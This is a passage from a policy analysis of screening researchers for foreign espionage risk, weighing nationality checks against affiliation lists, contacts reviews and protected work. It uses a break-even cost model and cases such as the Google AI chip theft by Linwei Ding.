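The true rate must be higher, because prosecutors never hear of some thefts and can't prove others. For it to reach 1 in 1,000 over two years, about 70 students would have to steal secrets for every one prosecuted. That is possible, since a university may not notice that someone has copied a file, and some harmful conduct, such as breaking a confidentiality agreement, may never lead to a criminal case. A rate of 1 in 100 would require about 700 thefts for each prosecution, which is hard to believe of Chinese doctoral students in general. It is more plausible for a small group working on, say, missile engines, because a foreign intelligence service would have more reason to approach them.

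The national laboratories may be such a target. Dabbar testified that Chinese nationals employed there had stolen inventions and taken them to China to commercialise. He also said that officials had found "many, many people working for China", some of them on joint nuclear weapons work. He gave no number and was arguing for tighter controls, but his account suggests that court records miss serious cases.

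According to the National Academies, the private intelligence firm Strider Technologies counted at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos between 1987 and 2021 and whom China recruited to continue military research there. That is about five a year, and it probably worries security officials more than any of the prosecutions. But taking a job in China is not theft, and the count doesn't come with the total number of Chinese scientists who passed through Los Alamos. A check on arrival could not have identified who would accept an offer a decade later. A ban could have kept many of them out, but the laboratory would then have lost the work they did for it.

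### Linwei Ding and the limits of a check

The best-documented theft of AI technology took place at a company, Google. Linwei Ding joined it as a software engineer in May 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, the network hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. In mid-2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

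A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit China's government (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). The theft convictions stand, although Ding is appealing. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports a sentence of one day less than 12 months in prison and more than $189,000 in restitution.

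It is unclear whether a nationality check would have applied to Ding. When a grand jury first indicted him, the Justice Department described him as a Chinese national living in California. That description would fit either a temporary worker, whom export law treats as a foreign person, or a permanent resident, whom it doesn't.

If he was a foreign person, a check in 2019 would probably have cleared him, because prosecutors said the thefts began three years later, while a Chinese company was trying to recruit him. If Google had repeated the check every two years, the May 2021 review would have come before the thefts, and the May 2023 review just after he had finished copying the files. The later review might have uncovered his new company and led to him losing his job seven months sooner, but the files were already in his own account by then.

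A ban on Chinese nationals without permanent residence might have prevented Ding's theft, but it would also have excluded every other engineer in the same position. Google eventually detected and reported the copying, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. A system that blocked large transfers to personal accounts could have stopped Ding on the first day, whatever his nationality.

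Existing nationality rules have also failed to stop some thefts. California Insider reports that engineer Gong Chenguang received 46 months in prison for stealing trade secrets about detecting nuclear missiles. Export law already restricts foreign persons' access to most such technology. Either Gong was not a foreign person or he had access despite the rules, and in both cases another nationality check might have added little.

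### When the check pays for itself

Adding a benefit to the worked example requires three more assumptions, which cover the two years before a new review would be due. Like the earlier ones, they are illustrative rather than measured.

| Symbol | Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Base rate: share of reviewed people who would do harm | 1 in 1,000 |
| s | Share of those people whom the review catches | 50% |
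| u | Share of the harms stopped that would not happen by another route | 50% |

Of the 1,200 people reviewed, 1.2 would do harm on average. The review catches half of them, or 0.6, but in half of those cases the same harm happens anyway, perhaps because a hacker steals the same files. The review therefore prevents 0.3 incidents, or about one for every three clusters of this size.

It pays for itself only if an average incident would cost more than $30.2 million divided by 0.3, which is about $101 million. As a formula, where C is the total cost of the check, n the number of people reviewed and H the break-even cost of an incident:

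H = C / (n × p × s × u)

The share of flagged people who are real threats depends heavily on the base rate. The last column of the table shows this share, assuming the review also flags 2% of harmless people by mistake (*false positives*).

| Base rate | Incidents prevented | Break-even cost of one incident | Flagged people who are real threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3 | $10m | 1 in 5 |
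| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 | $101m | 1 in 41 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03 | $1.0bn | 1 in 401 |

With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, about 1,199 of the people reviewed are harmless. The review wrongly flags 2% of them, or 24 people, and catches only 0.6 real threats on average. A flagged person is therefore probably innocent. Better reviewers would help, but false positives will greatly outnumber real threats whenever the threats are this rare.

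Such mistakes can ruin careers if officials treat a flag as proof. According to CSET, Anming Hu was the first professor to go on trial under the China Initiative. A judge acquitted him of six federal charges in 2021. On a cluster, a wrongly flagged person would probably be refused an account. The $30.2 million already includes the departure of 24 people, who may be the same 24 the review wrongly flags. If the wrongly flagged are 24 other people, and the refusals drive them out of the country too, the total rises to $42.2 million and the break-even cost to $141 million.

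The number of people reviewed hardly affects the break-even cost. Each review costs about $25,000, including lost work and departures, so reviewing half as many people would halve both the total cost and the number of incidents prevented. Reviewing a group with a higher base rate of incidents would help. A check on 100 people with access to secret chip designs could be worthwhile even if the same check on 1,200 ordinary users was not.

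Letting researchers work while they wait for the result would also help. The check would then cost $14.9 million, and the break-even cost would be about $50 million. The actual break-even cost would be slightly higher, because a thief could steal during the two-month wait.

### A ban in the same example

The senators' argument about hidden ties implies that a review catches fewer than 50% of threats. If it caught only 10%, an incident would have to cost $503 million for the check to pay for itself. So if the senators are right, reviews are poor value, but it doesn't follow that a ban is better value.

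A ban on all 1,200 people would stop every harmful person among them from using the cluster. If half of the harms still happened by another route, the ban would prevent 0.6 incidents, twice as many as the review. Suppose that over two years a tenth of those banned left the country, at a loss of $500,000 each, and the rest lost only a quarter of their work because they found other computers or topics. The departures would cost $60 million and the lost work $81 million, bringing the ban's total cost, including document checks, to $141.5 million.

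The break-even cost would then be about $236 million per incident, more than twice the review's. The ban would prevent 0.3 more incidents than the review and cost $111 million more, or $371 million per additional incident. A ban is the better choice only if reviews catch very few threats and each incident is extremely costly. Both might be true in a weapons laboratory, but that is much less plausible for a university's computers.

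### Deterrence and departures

The calculation leaves out people the check deters. If a Chinese company asks a student to copy code, the student may refuse after learning that investigators will look into outside jobs. If the check deterred as many harmful people as it caught, and half of their harms still happened some other way, it would prevent 0.6 incidents in all and the break-even cost would fall to about $50 million.

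Nobody seems to have measured this effect, and there are reasons to doubt it is large. An intelligence service that knows the rules can choose recruits who have clean records or nationalities the check doesn't cover. People who, like Ding, decide to steal only after years in a job are not thinking about theft when they apply, so monitoring and the threat of prison are more likely to matter for them.

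The check can also send knowledge abroad. In the example, it drives away 24 people and prevents 0.3 incidents, so 80 researchers leave for every incident prevented. If many of them go to China, they legally take years of training and experience with them. The National Academies describe this movement of know-how as inherent in international education and scientific collaboration. A government trying to keep expertise from a rival could therefore lose more through the departures than it protects through the check. Whether it does depends on how much more damaging a stolen secret is than an experienced scientist's general knowledge.

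### Which harms could cost $100 million

Most of what an ordinary user could take from a shared academic cluster is worth far less than $100 million. Researchers usually intend to publish their results, so stealing them early gives a rival a head start of a few months. That could be a disaster for a doctoral student whose idea appears under someone else's name, but it does little harm to national security.

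A user could also run calculations for someone abroad who is not allowed access to advanced chips. GAO lists modelling nuclear explosions as one military use of such chips. But computing time is cheap compared with the break-even cost. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per processor, 500 processors would cost about $1.1 million for a month. Using $101 million worth would take roughly 3,800 processors running nonstop for a year, which the operator would surely notice.

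Rent understates the harm if a foreign army has no other way to get the computing power, but it often has one. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences to sell China Nvidia's H200 chips, which are just below the most advanced, and began considering applications case by case (Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026)). Smuggling is another route, and a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro has faced criminal charges over exports to China (The Next Web). If only 10% of the harms the checks stop are really prevented, because the rest would happen through these other routes, the break-even cost is $503 million.

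The case for reviewing people is much stronger at a cluster with closely held technology than at one that mainly trains students' models. Some of the chip designs in Ding's case were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and reduce its dependence on Nvidia, according to Reuters. A competitor that used them successfully could plausibly cost Google more than $100 million, and the restitution order doesn't measure their value. The weights of an unreleased commercial model could be worth as much, because anyone who copied them would get the model without paying to train it.

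Even there, a user's account normally gives access only to that person's own projects. Administrators could copy everyone's files, but there may be only a few dozen of them. Reviewing 30 administrators at $25,000 each would cost $750,000, so the government could check them far more thoroughly than 1,200 users.

The largest possible harms, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack on a power grid, could easily exceed a billion dollars. They could justify a check even at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, if that rate counted only harms of that size. Stealing trade secrets is much more common than plotting mass murder, so it would be a mistake to combine the frequency of theft with the damage from mass murder. Nationality is also a weak guide to who would do such things.

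### The 2022 exemption for chip technology

The US government faced a decision of this kind in 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* placed sweeping restrictions on sales of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chip-making equipment to China. Under the usual deemed-export rule, American companies would also have needed licences to show the related technology to many of their Chinese employees, but the bureau exempted them.

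The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Excluding Deemed Exports and Reexports from 15 C.F.R. § 742.6(a)(6)* (2023) reports that BIS discussed the exemption with the National Security Council, and that the Departments of Defense, State and Energy cleared it. The agencies concluded that requiring licences could harm American companies' innovation and technological leadership. Export control law treats that leadership as part of national security and requires officials to consider how controls affect it. BIS also expected companies to protect their own secrets, since a leak could threaten their survival and expose them to prosecution.

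The inspector general warned that the exemption could let Chinese nationals pass on technology useful to China's armed forces. Without licence applications, BIS no longer had the information it normally used to judge whether a particular person was suitable. It was relying partly on companies' internal controls but had never checked whether they worked. The inspector general recommended that BIS consider a plan to reduce the risk.

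The warning cited no actual leak. The closest test of it is Ding's theft, which became public five months later. He began copying files on Google's AI chips months before the exemption took effect in October 2022, and continued for six months afterwards. His case supports the inspector general's worry about relying on company controls that nobody inspects. It doesn't show that the exemption was a mistake, because he already had access and was already copying files when it took effect. A licence requirement would have helped only if he was a foreign person and reviewers had discovered a job offer he was keeping secret.

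In a later audit, the inspector general accepted the exemption but repeated the call for a plan, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS had declined to write one, apparently because it thought the companies' controls and its own outreach were sufficient. The auditors also looked at 76 of the 17,801 licences BIS had approved for exports to China in the five years before October 2022 and found none that broke the rules. That is mildly reassuring about the licensing system, but with a sample of 76, the true error rate could still be as high as about 4%, or 700 licences.

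None of these agencies published an estimate of the base rate, the harm a leak would do or the innovation that licences would have prevented. Their decision is therefore evidence of what well-informed officials believed, including those responsible for defence, but outsiders can't check the reasoning. BIS made a similar choice in January 2025. Its rule controlling exports of the most advanced AI models' weights did not apply to deemed exports either, according to the American law firm Perkins Coie. BIS later told its staff not to enforce the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order did cover Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for two weeks.

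## Screening by affiliation, conduct and sensitivity of the work

Nationality-based screening selects people for review by their citizenship, and almost all of them are harmless. A government could instead screen by a researcher's employer, by the researcher's own contacts and conduct, or by how dangerous the work is. Each approach checks different people and misses different threats.

| What the rule looks at | People it checks | Information it uses | Main costs | Main failures |
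|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer or funder | Grant holders and their collaborators | Lists of organisations, researchers' own disclosures | Lost joint projects, paperwork | Misses hidden ties, excludes harmless employees |
| Contacts and conduct | People who can reach sensitive technology | Travel, finances, outside jobs, foreign contacts | Reviews, loss of privacy | Mistakes family ties for danger, misses people with clean records |
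| The work itself | Only people inside a protected area | A judgement about which results are dangerous | Secure buildings, staff, slower research | Protects too much or too little |

### Lists of institutions

The National Science Foundation (NSF) used to weigh the risks and benefits of each grant holder's ties to flagged foreign institutions. In July 2026 its letter to the research community, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, announced a ban instead. NSF reasoned that the government had already found these organisations dangerous enough to restrict, so measures to reduce the risk of working with them were "not sufficient".

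Under the ban, nobody may spend NSF money on research with a listed organisation or its employees. While a grant lasts, its senior researchers also may not hold a post at such an organisation or take research money from it. They and their university must certify compliance with these rules when they apply.

Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* counts 12 government lists that NSF will use for its funding ban. The University of California, San Francisco warns its researchers that the lists come from different laws with different purposes. Some organisations are listed for reasons other than stealing research. In *Moolenaar*, a statement from the House Select Committee on China, chairman John Moolenaar praised the ban for stopping work with "human rights abusers" as well as security risks. He has proposed a bill to extend it to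 all federal research funding.

One advantage of lists is that researchers can look up an organisation before they start a project. They could not do this under the 2020 visa proclamation because it named no organisations. Another is that the ban treats an American-born professor with a second job at a listed university the same as a Chinese-born one.

### How a list can work as a nationality rule

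The NSF ban does not depend on citizenship. It covers a German chemist employed by a listed university in Nanjing but not a Chinese citizen employed in Ohio. It still affects Chinese scientists far more than others because the lists include so many Chinese institutions.

The ban seems narrower than the "nearly all Chinese research institutions" that the journal *Science* reported, in a passage quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*. 丁香园's *多所中国高校被封杀，将禁止几乎所有科研合作！美国再出新规* (2026), an article from a Chinese medical news site, found no listing for Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong or Zhejiang, all among the country's best, as whole universities. It did find Sichuan and Sun Yat-sen universities listed, and Inside Higher Ed's *NSF Won’t Fund Research Involving Chinese Scientists* (2026) adds Nanjing University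 and the University of Science and Technology of China. These are large universities that teach almost everything, so the ban applies to an ecologist at Sichuan as it does to a missile engineer at a military institute.

The ban also affects foreign students in the United States. The University of Rochester's *NSF Policy Restricting Collaborations with Certain Foreign Entities* warns professors that they will not be able to collaborate with former students and postdocs who join a listed institution, even on projects that began at Rochester. This may prevent a Chinese student who takes a job in Nanjing from finishing a project with a former supervisor, but not a French student who goes home to Lyon. Although no rule mentions nationality, a professor choosing between two such applicants has a reason to prefer the French one.

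Uncertainty about what the ban covers gives universities a reason to go further than it requires. NSF has not defined "research collaboration". *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*, an analysis by the American law firm Steptoe, says the term could include joint papers, visiting scholars and shared data. A university that recklessly signs a false certificate could face penalties under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government.

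The University of California (2026), which received $560 million in NSF awards in fiscal 2025, told the agency that the lists name organisations but not their staff, and can change during a grant. It asked NSF to require only reasonable diligence, so that a university would not be liable for a tie it could not have discovered. Without such a limit, a cautious administrator may find it safest to discourage all work with people in China.

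Other agencies have already put pressure on co-authors. According to a *Science* report described by R&D World, one NIH institute asked research centres to promise that their scientists would stop working with foreign co-authors on papers NIH had flagged. Such a promise covers colleagues because they have a foreign address, whether or not their institution is on any list.

A rule based on whole countries would be even broader. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed barring grant-funded collaboration with "countries of particular concern", foreign adversaries and countries under security restrictions. Zhang (2026) reports in *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* that the proposal could cut off grants for American work at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, because so many countries take part.

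The two rules would treat Omar Yaghi, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry in 2025, differently. Tsinghua recently recruited him from Berkeley, according to *美国科研新规损人不利己，几乎要全面禁止与中国科学家合作* (2026), an account of the *Science* report by the Chinese news site 观察者网. NSF grant holders could still work with him under the list, which does not include Tsinghua, but not under the budget office's proposal. In the same article, Denis Simon, a specialist in Chinese science policy, fears that politicians will eventually get anyone they want added to the list. If he is right, the difference between the two rules could shrink.

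Congress has delayed the budget office's grant rule until 11 December 2026, according to Granted's *Congress Froze the OMB Grant Rule Until December 11* (2026). McKenzie's *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (2026) reports that NSF has dropped some of its own most controversial grant proposals, but research groups are still asking it to narrow its limits on foreign collaboration.

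Canada uses a narrower rule. Since May 2024, its federal agencies have refused a grant only if the project would advance a listed sensitive technology and someone working on it has a current tie to a named research organisation. The original list had about 100 organisations, all in China, Iran and Russia. Most were Chinese, so the burden still falls mainly on people with ties to China. But researchers with such ties can still get grants for work outside the listed technologies, such as ecology, and those in a listed field, such as quantum physics, can apply once they end the ties.

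### Substantive contacts instead of citizenship

Section 126.18 of the ITAR, the State Department's rules on military technology, comes closer to individual screening. It applies to foreign organisations that already have American approval to receive such technology. For example, a British aircraft maker with this approval can share unclassified technology with an employee from a third country without asking Washington again if the employee has a British security clearance or the company has done its own screening of the employee.

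The company screens for *substantive contacts* with countries under American arms restrictions, including China. These include regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, and business or financial ties. Nationality alone does not bar anyone, so an engineer who left China as a child and has no ties there can pass. A British-born colleague who draws a salary from a Chinese arms company should fail.

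The rule's weakness is that "contact" covers ordinary family life. An engineer who phones her mother in Chengdu every week has continuing contact with a Chinese citizen. Under the rule, someone with substantive contacts is presumed to be a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise. A company that applied it literally would exclude most recent immigrants from China. A fairer reviewer would ask what the contact involves, but that takes time and judgement.

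### What a technology control plan contains

In July 2026, shortly after the order that briefly barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, Khawam and Schnabel proposed in Just Security that AI companies adapt the technology control plans that defence contractors, chip makers and universities have long used. BIS looks for six elements in such a plan, and each applies in practice to an AI company.

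Management commitment comes first, because an engineer facing a deadline will ignore the plan unless a senior person is responsible for it and has the authority to stop a project. Physical security keeps people without permission out of the rooms where controlled work happens. It matters less when staff can reach a model from home, so the plan then has to rely mostly on information security, through separate accounts, limits on copying and records of access.

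An aircraft maker can log who opened a blueprint, but an AI model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. Khawam and Schnabel therefore recommend that AI companies log employees' prompts to unreleased models and the models' outputs. The logs would deter misuse and show what had leaked, though they would also record much innocent work.

The company uses personnel screening to decide who gets which access. It also trains employees on what they may share, because someone can break the rules just by explaining a design to an unauthorized colleague. Through self-evaluation, the company tests whether the other five elements work.

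### Matching the check to the access

Khawam and Schnabel would make the screening stricter as an employee's access grows.

| What the employee can do | Check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work without access to sensitive systems | Legal status and restricted-party lists |
| Query unreleased models, or test models for help with weapons or hacking | Review of substantive contacts |
| Move a model's weights or switch off its safeguards | Detailed questionnaire, review of foreign ties and finances, continuous checks |

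Most employees would need only the first check, and a few would need the strictest. The government already grades its own posts by how much damage the holder could do.

Suppose the operator of the 10,000-user cluster in the earlier example spent $50 checking each user against the lists, and fully reviewed only 30 administrators and 100 people working with secret chip designs. Under that example's assumptions, each review would cost about $25,000, including lost work and departures. The total would be roughly $3.7 million, compared with $30.2 million for the nationality check.

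Reviewing fewer people also stops fewer thefts. If these 130 people were no more likely to steal than other users, a theft would have to cost about $114 million for the reviews to pay for themselves, slightly more than under the nationality check. Graduated vetting is better value only if the people it reviews can do more damage or foreign intelligence services are more likely to approach them. Both are plausible for administrators and chip designers. The advantage would disappear if a company kept moving ordinary jobs into the strictest level of vetting.

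Nationality would still matter under the proposal. Chinese citizens without permanent residence would still need a licence to see some controlled technology, and the State Department's policy is to refuse them military technical data. A company can't always predict whether a model's answer will count as such data. Khawam and Schnabel therefore expect companies to exclude these employees from some tests, such as attempts to get a model to help with a biological weapon, but not from all access to their models.

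### Privacy and employment law

A contacts review is more intrusive than a passport check. It can cover relatives, trips, debts and second jobs, and under continuous checks the questions go on after the person is hired. An employee who refuses to answer has to give up the work.

California gives workers the right to see background reports that outside firms prepare on them. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this right can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the candidate. Khawam and Schnabel suggest leaving the sensitive checks to the government, and also suggest that Congress could override the state's procedures for a few defined AI jobs.

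Lyons has a point, since a report that names an informant can't go to the person it describes. But the right to see a report also lets a worker find out that the investigator has confused two people with the same name. Most of the people a review flags are probably innocent, so removing that right would mainly harm people who had done nothing wrong. A compromise would be to give the worker a summary of the concern and let an independent official see the rest.

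Federal law also forbids employers to treat workers differently because of national origin, so a company that questioned only its Chinese-born engineers would be taking a legal risk. It can reduce that risk by asking everyone with the same access the same questions. Immigrants' answers would still count against them more often, because immigrants are more likely to have family abroad.

### Protecting a few areas and leaving the rest open

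Another approach is to identify dangerous work and protect only that work, so that most researchers need no check. This was official American policy as early as 1985. Under President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, the results of fundamental research were to stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government was to classify any results it needed to control.

In the Quincy Institute brief *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, Simon (2026) calls his version "smart openness". Education and fundamental research would be open by default, with safeguards for defined areas such as advanced chip manufacturing and military uses of AI. Reviewers could consider nationality, but it would not decide the case. He also wants the government to pay for universities' security offices, because universities facing vague demands without extra money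 tend to block harmless work out of caution.

The brief makes a stronger case for the value of foreign researchers than for the practicality of its plan. Simon asks for clear, regularly updated lists of sensitive areas but doesn't draw one up. Drawing one up is difficult because a term like "military-relevant AI" could mean a targeting system or almost any improvement in image recognition.

*Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* (Donovan 2026), a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, deals more directly with who would decide which research is sensitive. Donovan, who used to work on research security at the White House, points out that NSF and NIH have no officials with the authority to classify new information as secret, so they have to ask another agency. He has heard that such reviews almost never happen. He would give the heads of NSF and NIH the authority to classify, so that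 universities no longer have to guess which open research the government secretly regards as sensitive.

Donovan also argues that excluding people can help a rival. An agency that rejects a scientist because of a foreign affiliation protects its money, but the scientist keeps the idea and now has a reason to take it elsewhere. His main example is Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, whom the United States detained and deported in the 1950s on suspicion of communist sympathies. Qian went on to build China's missile and space programmes.

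Qian's story is a good warning, but one extreme case doesn't show how often rejected scientists help a foreign army. A supporter of exclusion could also reply that Qian was valuable to China because the United States had let him learn so much. Donovan's argument is more convincing for ordinary grant applicants, who have no secrets to take with them but may have good ideas.

Exclusion also leaves Americans knowing less about Chinese science. Donovan notes that the military-linked universities the United States tries hardest to isolate are among China's best in science and technology. Scientists who used to visit their laboratories could tell when an intelligence report was wrong. The benefit of such visits is hard to measure, but it grows as China takes the lead in more fields.

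Guarding sensitive work is expensive. Donovan cites an estimate by the JASON group, based on costs at the University of Oklahoma, that a warehouse for controlled experiments and an office building suitable for classified work would cost $1–2 million a year to own and run. Four security staff would cost another $1 million. This would roughly double the cost of a research programme with a budget of $1–3 million. Several programmes could share the buildings, but small universities might still be unable to afford them.

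The cost is a strong reason to keep the protected areas small, and so is the effect on foreign researchers. Security clearances normally go only to US citizens, so when the government classifies a project, it excludes nearly every foreign researcher on it, including permanent residents whom export law would have admitted. This approach spares foreign researchers only if most work stays outside the protected areas.

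On a shared cluster, the operator could leave publishable projects open to every user and put confidential chip designs on separate machines. This would not prevent all harm, because several harmless papers may reveal something dangerous when someone combines them. Donovan acknowledges that AI makes combining them faster. He would rather govern such uses of AI than close the research, since American scientists need to read the papers too.

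### Hidden ties and pressure from abroad

People can hide their affiliations, and Beijing can threaten people who have none. These are serious problems for an affiliation list, and the senators who want to ban Chinese nationals from the national laboratories would raise both.

Checking affiliations against a list does not reveal a secret contract. Universities can compare grant files with published papers, as NIH did, but this catches only people who mentioned the tie in print. A nationality check would send more people to a reviewer, who would still have to find the contract. Government reviewers have a better chance of finding it than a university does because they can consult intelligence records. The government could use that access to help universities by checking everyone who applies for sensitive access, regardless of nationality.

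Coercion is harder to deal with, because the person may have had nothing to hide when the check took place. Limits on what an employee can do alone matter more here. If copying a model's weights requires two people's approval, and the system blocks large transfers to private accounts, a threatened engineer can't easily hand over the files. Logs may also reveal an attempt in time to stop it.

Employers can also make threats easier to report. An engineer who expects help might tell her company's security office that police in Nanjing have visited her father. She is less likely to do so if she could lose her job over a foreign contact, which is a danger of applying the substantive-contacts rule too strictly.

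None of these measures stops someone from describing a design from memory. Excluding everyone from a hostile country would prevent some of those leaks, but not those by people the ban doesn't cover. The case for exclusion is therefore strongest for the few posts where remembered knowledge alone could do grave damage, such as those in nuclear weapons design. It is very weak for research that the scientists are about to publish.
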